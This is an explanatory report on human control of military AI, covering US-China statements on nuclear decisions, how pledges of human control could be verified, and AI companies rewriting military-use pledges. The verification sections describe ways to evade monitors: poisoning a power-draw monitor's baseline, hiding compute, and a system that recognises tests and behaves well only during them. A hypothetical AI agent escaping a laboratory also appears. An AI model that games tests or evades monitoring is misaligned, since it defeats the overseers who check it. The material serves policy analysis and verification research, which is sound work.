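| November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding | United States and China, by the American account | No "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | Spoken account |

### Nuclear decisions

In a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in August 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers work before a leader's decision, such as interpreting radar data, and work after it, such as transmitting the order. The three governments have some room in applying it, because they judge for themselves which actions are "critical".

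The United States then tried to get other states to make the same commitment. In February 2023 it published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version included the nuclear clause, in almost the same words, for every endorsing state to accept. The final version, published that November, omitted it. The three governments did not withdraw their own promise, but other states could now endorse the declaration without saying anything about nuclear weapons. The clause reappeared in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action from a summit on military AI in Seoul. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

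Two months later China accepted a shorter version. After Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said the two had affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account of the meeting included the same commitment, so neither government can easily deny it. But the wording doesn't cover the actions that inform the decision or carry it out.

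Russia joined none of these statements. Under its 2024 nuclear doctrine, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, which implies that a person will make the decision, but the doctrine sets no limits on AI in the systems that would warn or advise him.

Attempts to get a joint commitment from all the nuclear powers have failed. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had already made its own promise of human control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed final document, as the previous two had, so it produced no joint commitment on AI from the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises.

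### Judgment, control and conventional weapons

Outside the nuclear field, governments disagree about what human control means. Military engineers call a person "in the loop" if a weapon waits for that person's approval before it fires, and "on the loop" if the weapon fires by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment but neither of these arrangements. A commander can exercise that judgment in advance by choosing which weapon to send, where, for how long and against what kinds of target.

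Under the 2023 version of the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without consulting any other country.

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Under most definitions, the person responsible must understand what the weapon will do, have enough time to think, and be able to intervene. American diplomats have resisted the phrase, arguing that the right amount of control varies by weapon and that a guided missile can be more accurate than a soldier who controls every shot.

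China has called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined in a 2022 paper for UN talks by five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself, and its abilities can grow beyond what people expected.

China's paper seems to require that a weapon have all five characteristics to be banned, so a manufacturer could escape the ban by adding an off switch. China would give up very little, because few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop. The paper treats highly autonomous weapons as acceptable if they comply with the laws of war and people can suspend them at any time.

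Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty. It accepts that people should control weapons but says each state should decide how.

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India voted against, and the United States voted in favour. When the disarmament committee approved another resolution in November 2025, by 156 votes to 5, the United States joined Russia in opposing it. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show that most governments want negotiations and that some of the strongest military powers do not.

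The summits on military AI have lost the support of the United States and China. Both countries endorsed the general "call to action" from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the second, in Seoul. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. The American refusal followed a change of president, so the text may not have been the main reason for it.

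### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold official talks on AI, as Xinhua confirmed in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the first round took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September.

Trump played down what the visit would achieve. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Two days later, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

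*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which match almost clause by clause. The main difference is that the White House refers to "super intelligence" or "SI", the Trump administration's name for all AI, while China's State Council refers to "AI". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The difference in wording is trivial, but it shows that an American description of what China has agreed to may not match what China publishes.

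The incident channel is the firmest result of the 2026 meetings, because both governments have confirmed it in writing. They also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz notes that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what they would tell each other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

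Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that its own accident is too small to report. An AI agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory and reached an American power company would probably be serious enough to report. It is less clear that either government would report an agent that escaped but did no damage, though that warning could be the most useful kind because it might come in time to prevent harm.

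### What they said about Shenzhen

In a speech in New York about relations with China on 10 November, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not have limited what either military could do.

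Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the meeting. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view. It does distinguish proposals from agreements, since it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The report does not mention military AI.

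Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it was good to have "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for human control with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The same day, the White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a notice about a broadcast rather than an agreed text, publicised a Fox News interview in which Trump discussed super intelligence.

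The specific promise about military decisions came from Bessent, in an interview with CNBC on 20 November.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Confirmed by the White House in September | Confirmed by the State Council in September |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump says both leaders favoured them | Absent from Xinhua's report on Shenzhen |
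| AI should remain under human control | Bessent says both leaders agreed, for military decisions | Xi called for it, without mentioning military use |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent says both leaders agreed | Absent from Xinhua's report on Shenzhen |

Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since official summaries leave out much of what leaders discuss. But the two governments' accounts also differed in May, when the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). China did publish the nuclear commitment after Lima. Until it does the same for Shenzhen, it can easily deny having made the promise. Trump and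 Xi have an early chance to publish a joint text at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne reports they are due to meet again.

### What the Shenzhen promise covers

In one interview, Bessent described the promise in three ways that would each permit different things. He first said people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched" without a human being involved.

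The first version is so broad that the United States already breaks it. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because a sailor would be too slow. Such weapons do not need modern AI, but a rule about "any" military decision would presumably apply to a version that used it. Bessent probably did not mean that the Navy would give up these weapons.

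The third version is much narrower. If a general sends 500 drones to attack an enemy's air defences and they choose their own targets for two days, the attack complies because a human was involved in launching it. Under the first version, a human would also have to be involved each time a drone chose a target.

Nobody has said what makes an operation "major". The number of troops or weapons would be the simplest test, but it would exclude the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020 and brought the two countries close to war. A test based on casualties would exclude a cyberattack that shut down a port without hurting anyone. The risk of escalation is the most relevant test, but commanders can only guess at it beforehand, and an AI system deciding whether its own action was major would have to make the same guess.

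"Involved" is just as vague. It could describe an officer who approves each strike, one who watches a screen and can press a stop button, or one who wrote the rules the software follows but is absent when it runs.

### What counts as the decision to use nuclear weapons

The Lima statement is more precise because it concerns one type of weapon and a recognisable event. Read literally, "the decision to use" means the moment when a leader authorises a launch. Before that, someone or something has to detect an attack, judge whether it is real, predict where the missiles will land and list possible responses. The statement does not clearly cover any of these steps.

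Armed forces are most likely to want AI for these jobs. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI could inform leaders faster but that a human must always make the decision. That position is consistent with the Lima statement even if AI provides nearly all the information leaders use. It is harder to reconcile with the 2022 statement, which also requires human control of the critical actions that inform a decision.

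A December 2024 act of Congress makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Under this principle, software should not be able to turn an order into a launch by itself. The principle does not limit software that advises the president to give the order.

### A launch that keeps the promise

Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and one uses AI to combine its satellite and radar data. At midnight the system reports that submarine-launched missiles are heading for the state's capital and its missile silos and will arrive in 14 minutes. By 12:03 officers have reached the president. They have not had time to study the raw data, so they read out the system's summary and its top-ranked response, which is to launch the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. The missiles must leave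 by 12:09. The president asks whether the system is reliable, hears that it detects 99% of real attacks, and approves the launch at 12:07.

The state has kept the Lima promise because a human made the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has also kept the Shenzhen promise, in every version Bessent gave, because a human was involved in launching a major military operation. It might even claim to have met the 2022 standard because officers were watching the system throughout.

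But the president had no good way of judging the warning. Even if a system detects 99% of real attacks, most of its warnings may still be false, because real attacks are so rare. Imagine 100,000 days as tense as this one, with an attack on 100 of them. The system would detect 99 of the attacks. If it also raised a false alarm on 0.5% of the other days, it would produce about 500 false warnings. Only 99 of about 599 warnings would be real, or about 17%.

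A second, independent source of evidence would greatly change the estimated chance of a real attack. Suppose a separate radar network detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If it confirmed the warning, the chance would rise from 17% to about 95%. If it detected nothing, the chance would fall to 2%.

However, if the same AI system interprets both the satellite and the radar data, it may make the same mistake twice. In the worst case, the second report adds no information, and the officers would think they had two independent warnings and be 95% sure of an attack when the real chance was still 17%. The state could therefore keep a person in charge of the launch while AI removed that person's best protection against error.

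Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did have that protection in September 1983, when satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, ground radars had not confirmed the launch, and he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had some knowledge that did not come from the machine and a reason to distrust it, which none of the declarations on nuclear decisions explicitly guarantees.

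People have approved machines' mistakes in less extreme situations. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed this account and said its analysts examined targets independently.

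To make human control meaningful, a government could promise to require at least two sources of warning that do not depend on the same AI system, and an officer whose job is to argue that the warning is false. It could also rule out any plan that depends on launching within minutes, though this would be a much larger sacrifice for a state that relies on vulnerable silos. A rival would find the first two requirements hard to check from outside.

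### Whether vague promises are worth making

Supporters of vague statements can cite China's acceptance of one. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That September, China would not endorse the Seoul text, which referred to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but in November it accepted the shorter wording in Lima. Demanding the full 2022 language might have produced no statement at all.

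Regular talks may also be useful even if they produce little in writing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". An official who has already met the person answering an incident line may more readily believe that an incident was accidental. A public promise can also help people inside a government. Since Lima, a Chinese officer who objects to a proposed nuclear system has been able to cite a commitment that Xi made in person. American officers could already cite the 2022 statement.

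Critics reply that the promises required no sacrifice because no government wanted to do what they forbid. Leaders have little reason to hand their most important power to a computer. Even the Soviet Union, which feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, rejected a fully automatic launch system in the 1980s. It instead built Perimeter, which could transmit launch orders after an attack but left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

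The critics are mostly right about the present, but a few people have wanted what the promise forbids. In 2019 the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated system that could use AI to respond to a nuclear attack. They argued that faster missiles were leaving presidents too little time. If warning times continue to shrink, that idea may gain supporters, and a promise that required no sacrifice in 2024 could become a real constraint that governments would be more tempted to break.

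The wording governments have avoided is better evidence of which options they want to keep than the wording they have accepted. The United States dropped the nuclear clause from its own declaration in 2023, China has not publicly accepted the word "informing", and neither country endorsed the A Coruña text. If China extended the Lima promise to early warning and advice, it would be giving up something its armed forces might actually want, so American planners would have more reason to take the promise seriously.

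## Could anyone verify human control of AI?

No government can currently verify that a rival keeps people in control of its military AI. Outsiders can find large data centres, and inspectors could examine the machines inside, but no instrument can detect whether an officer weighed a decision or merely approved a computer's proposal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* warns that countries may have "no means of verification of human control" over each other's nuclear weapons.

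Verifying human control means checking several claims that need different kinds of evidence. If a state promised that its armed drones would attack only after an officer approved each target, a rival's inspectors would have five questions.

| Question | Possible evidence | How far current methods reach |
|---|---|---|
| Does the hardware exist, and where? | Satellite images, sales records, site visits | Well for large data centres, badly for small ones and for chips inside weapons |
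| Which program is running on it? | Signed software, logs, sensors | Some laboratory successes, but little that could withstand a determined state |
| Does the program behave as claimed? | Tests, study of the model's inner workings | Can expose a fault but cannot rule one out |
| Can a person stop it? | Demonstrations | Well on the day, badly for wartime |
| Does that person exercise real judgement? | Exercises, interviews, records of decisions | Hardly at all |

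### Finding the hardware

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Their cooling equipment makes them recognisable. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all the smaller ones.

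Sales records help fill the gap. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could fully rule out a government hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require states to gather their AI chips at declared sites, where inspectors could watch them. It cites START I, a 1991 nuclear treaty that led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that smaller-scale checks on exported chips, such as auditor-directed video tours of data centres, could test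 methods for a later treaty.

These proposals mostly aim to control the training and mass use of very large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) covers only activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, and notes that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A drone can recognise tanks using a chip it carries on board, so inspectors could account for every data centre in a country and still not know whether its drones wait for human permission to fire.

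### What random inspections would catch

Suppose a treaty covers 100 military sites, and five of them run forbidden software that lets drones attack without approval. Inspectors visit 20 sites at random. They miss every violator only if all five are among the 80 sites they skip, which has a chance of 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96, or about 32%. They find at least one violator the other 68% of the time. Three separate rounds of inspections would raise this to about 97%.

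The calculation assumes that a violating site will still be in violation when the inspectors reach the machines. This is reasonable for a large chemical stockpile, because a government cannot destroy one while inspectors wait at the gate and then rebuild it overnight. But a technician can replace a program in minutes and restore it after the inspectors leave. If each violator has a 90% chance of making the switch in time, the inspectors' chance of catching anyone in the first round drops from 68% to about 10%. If the treaty gives a day's notice, the inspectors' chance is close to zero.

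An inspection visit provides evidence only about the day it takes place, so more inspectors would not solve this problem. To know what ran on other days, inspectors would need equipment that keeps recording after they leave.

### Watching the machines between visits

One approach is to make the chip report what it runs. A developer can digitally sign an approved program, and a chip with secure boot checks for valid signatures on its basic software as it starts up. The chip can then send inspectors a signed report of what it has loaded, which is called attestation. Nvidia's H100 has versions of both features, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that they protect cloud customers from one another and are much less secure against a state that has the chip in its own laboratory. A rival would also have to trust the manufacturer, and China has little reason to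 believe a report signed with keys that an American company built into the chip.

Tamper-evident logs make it hard to alter past records undetected. In a common design, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later code. If a drone base sent inspectors its latest code each evening, it could not alter that day's records afterwards without the inspectors noticing. The base could still make false entries, or fly some drones from a second computer that kept no log.

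Other proposals put the recording device outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that both sides could trust to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips. Inspectors could then analyse this data, but the gateway would not find chips that the state had not declared.

Sensors on the power supply have produced the most striking recent result. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current probe to one Nvidia chip and recorded it doing permitted work, which meant running a trained model or sitting idle. A monitoring program learned these patterns and raised an alarm when later readings departed from them. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which the chip switched to secretly training a model, with a typical delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm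 in 8.8 hours of permitted work. (If 10,000 chips each gave false alarms at that rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 an hour.)

The method works only if the reference recording contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. Inspectors would have had no warning, because the monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still caught training that the operator did not try to hide. Verifying human control would also be harder than detecting training. Training a model draws current in a different pattern from running one, but a targeting program that waits for approval might draw current in almost the same pattern as one that does not.

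Measuring total power use is less informative. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an operator using Nvidia's A100 chips could hide computing equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The operator does the declared work with less energy than inspectors expect and uses the saved energy for undeclared work. Under the strictest conditions they considered, in which inspectors had much more access, the limit on hidden computing fell to about 6%.

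Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based tools and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters built into chips, for example, might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification. If rivals could not trust any monitoring, they could still switch their chips off in front of each other's inspectors. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because the owners would lose the chips' economic benefits. Switching chips off also would not help verify a pledge to keep people in control of systems that are running.

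### Testing what the program does

Even if inspectors knew exactly which program was running, they would still have to find out what it would do. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, missile inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent test. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

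Inspectors can instead run the program many times and check whether it asks for approval. A program that fails to ask in 0.3% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, and a busy drone force might make thousands of attacks. The tests also have to resemble real use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Baker and colleagues also point out that a dishonest developer might build a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

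A state could make inspection easier by taking the decision to fire out of the AI model. The drone's weapon could have a separate lock that opens only when it receives an officer's code. Such a lock needs only a few lines of ordinary software, which engineers from both countries could read in full without having to understand the model. The owner could still remove the lock after the inspection. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes technical talks on a similar safeguard for nuclear command, in which automated "firebreaks" would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

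### The stop button and the person beside it

A demonstration is the simplest way to check that a person can stop a system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites a UN report's list of what operators of autonomous weapons should be able to do: exercise judgement, restrict the targets, area and duration of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the weapon. Inspectors could pick a drone at random, wait until it was tracking a practice target, and ask the operator to demonstrate everything on the list except judgement.

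Human control that worked in the demonstration might fail in a war. The enemy could jam the drone's stop signal, or the drone's own commanders could change its settings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it, may shift between a mode in which a person authorises the attack and one in which the AI carries it out alone. Both modes can be part of the same approved program, so inspectors could not learn from even a perfect record of the software which mode a commander would choose.

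Finding out whether an operator exercises judgement is harder still. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, reproduces a list of features that inspectors could look for. People should understand how the system works, be able to monitor its reliability, and have explicit rules for using it. Inspectors could check for most of these in training courses and manuals, but an officer who knows the manual can still approve every target without thinking.

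A better test would be for examiners to mix ten false targets into a list of 100 during an exercise and count how many the officer rejected. An officer who approved all 100 would not be exercising much control. But the host government would probably send its best officers, who would know that foreigners were watching and that no one would die if they took their time. Those officers might still defer to the computer in a real crisis.

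*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes measuring human control with a weighted score. The score combines how well a state can understand, predict and override a system, how much time it has to intervene, and how well it can audit the system's decisions later. The paper's search found no published basis for weighting these factors. A state could therefore give little weight to time and defend a high score even if its officers had only seconds to intervene.

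The people involved may be the best source of evidence. Three of the six approaches Baker and colleagues recommend rely on people: protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These need little new technology. An officer who describes approving targets without looking at them would reveal more to a rival than any sensor could. But it is unclear how well these approaches would work, because a small, loyal unit may keep its secrets, and few armed forces would let foreigners question the officers who handle their most sensitive weapons.

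### When an inspection helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why states sign so few arms agreements, because a state could always prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. Their explanation is that inspections must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage, and these requirements can conflict.

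Coe and Vaynman model a state that could secretly build a weapon and a rival that watches it. If future benefits count almost as much as present ones, a deal without inspections can hold when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival's spies notice work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from the deal, and so the most the rival could offer for compliance. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work.

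Suppose that λ is 10%, G is 100 and k is 1, so the temptation to cheat is 9. If spies notice 20% of unsuccessful attempts, a cheater loses the deal 28% of the time, and S must be at least 32 to deter cheating. Inspections that raised detection to 90% would lower the required S to about 10, as long as they revealed nothing else of value. But if inspectors also learned where to aim their missiles, the inspected state might be safer with no deal at all.

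Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that his weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors boarding them.

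Better technology can make the trade-off worse. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools such as small satellites and AI can make agreements harder to reach if they help a state spy as well as monitor.

### Inside a nuclear command system

The trade-off between verification and secrecy is especially severe for nuclear command. To confirm that two warning systems do not share the same AI model, an inspector would have to see which sensors feed each one, how the software combines their data, and what level of evidence triggers an alert. With the same information, a rival could work out how to blind the sensors or hide an attack just below the alert level.

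Evidence of human deliberation would be dangerous too. If inspectors watched several drills and found that the president and senior officers always took at least eight minutes to authorise a launch, they would have excellent evidence of human control. But the rival would also learn that a missile arriving in seven minutes could destroy the command centre before anyone gave the order. The inspected state might respond by letting junior officers launch without the president or by automating part of the process, so the inspection could weaken the human control it was meant to confirm.

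Governments that will not describe their command systems in public are unlikely to open them to a rival. Su and colleagues call these systems opaque and note that China's definition of them mainly covers software, while the American definition includes a much wider set of infrastructure. States have also not specified which actions leading to a nuclear decision must stay in human hands, so an inspector would not know what to look for.

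To protect secrets during inspections of commercial data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest small computing clusters that both sides help to secure, where inspectors could check samples of work. In principle, such a cluster could report only whether the samples matched the operator's declaration. But generals seem very unlikely to recommend this method for nuclear command, because their state would have to connect a device that its rival had helped to build to the network that carries its launch orders, or at least copy data from that network to the device.

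### Building confidence without proof

Fujimoto and Benz describe confidence-building measures as ways to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits on weapons. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many former supporters of binding arms control decided in the 1990s that voluntary transparency and joint projects could reduce nuclear dangers faster than treaties could.

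The easiest first step is to publish procedures. India has said publicly that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use. Kimball wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A published procedure may be false, but it gives foreign intelligence agencies something specific to look for. If a state said that two officers must approve every drone strike, an intercepted order with one name on it would be evidence of a breach.

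Rivals could also agree on testing standards without having to show each other their code. For example, two governments might promise to test warning software against a set number of simulated false alarms before it enters service, and to announce when each system has passed.

Rival states can also share safety techniques. In the 1960s, American officials publicised the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks. The AI equivalent might be a way of training officers that makes them less likely to defer to a computer. A technique that makes a missile-warning system more reliable would be harder to share, because it would also make the rival's forces more effective.

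Notifications and exercises deal with misunderstandings. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Governments could give similar notice before testing a large group of autonomous drones near a border. Officers from both sides could rehearse what they would say to each other if a drone crossed the border by mistake.

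### Pledges that states want to keep

Supporters of these measures can argue that proof is unnecessary when a state has no wish to cheat. Coe and Vaynman's condition supports this argument. If a state would lose more than it gained from the forbidden act, the right-hand side is negative, and the promise holds even if the rival cannot detect a breach. States probably have no wish to break the pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. The main danger is then an accident or a misreading of the other side, and better testing and early warnings help with both.

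In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) rejects the assumption that rivals share such interests. He argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, so they have no interest in stability as the United States defines it, and meaningful arms control with them is impossible. This is a strong argument against relying on their goodwill where they could gain by cheating, but it is weaker when applied to accidents, because a government that wants to change the world order still does not want its own software to start a nuclear war.

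The objection is much more serious for ordinary weapons. States buy autonomous systems largely because they are fast and can work without constant supervision, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that it seems paradoxical to acquire such systems and then limit them to satisfy a requirement for human control. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine used large numbers of AI-guided drones in 2024 and 2025, and that these had become better at recognising targets and navigating despite enemy interference. Suppose that under heavy jamming, drones that need an officer's approval hit 20% of their targets, while drones that choose for themselves hit 60%. An army that was losing would be under great pressure to stop requiring approval, whatever procedures it had published.

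Its opponent would probably not find out in time, because the attacks would look the same and the attacker would hold the records. If the opponent had trusted the published procedures and kept its own officers in charge of every shot, its drones would be less effective than the attacker's.

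## Do AI companies keep their pledges about dangerous uses?

OpenAI and Google promised to keep their AI out of weapons or war, and both later rewrote their promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused in 2026 to drop two limits on military use, and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) banned the company's products. None of these pledges stopped the government from looking for another supplier.

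### Why rivals watch companies

Companies build the most capable AI systems and sell them to governments. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small for AI, so a model that summarises documents for a bank may also summarise intelligence for a general.

A foreign planner who cannot inspect American drones might study the terms on which American companies sell their software. If the only models good enough to choose targets came from companies that forbade that use, an American promise to keep humans in control would be easier to believe.

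This evidence matters little if an army can get a model without the company's consent. Chinese military researchers built a system called ChatBIT on Llama, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company could not take the files back.

### Two rewritten pledges

Google made its pledge under pressure from its staff. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reports that more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that Pichai called the new principles "concrete standards" but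 did not specify how Google would be accountable for keeping them. OpenAI's ban was a line in its usage policy, the rules its customers accept.

| Company | Old wording | New wording | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" | 10 January 2024 |
| Google | No weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with international law and human rights | 4 February 2025 |

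OpenAI did not announce that it had removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses. A spokesman told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*, 2024). He later added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason is more convincing, because the ban was already clear.

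Lucy Suchman, a scholar of AI and war, told The Intercept that the new wording might let OpenAI support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons, narrowly defined. The company was seeking defence customers by October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). In December it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones.

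Google was more open about its reasons. In *Responsible AI*, two senior Google executives wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead it, and that democracies should win. Google still promised to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks, but it makes that assessment itself. It can now accept a weapons project, which the old list would have required it to refuse whatever the benefits.

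AI companies can rewrite their pledges, so they don't need to break them. OpenAI and Google both rewrote theirs without advance notice, and neither needed anyone's permission.

### The dispute over Claude

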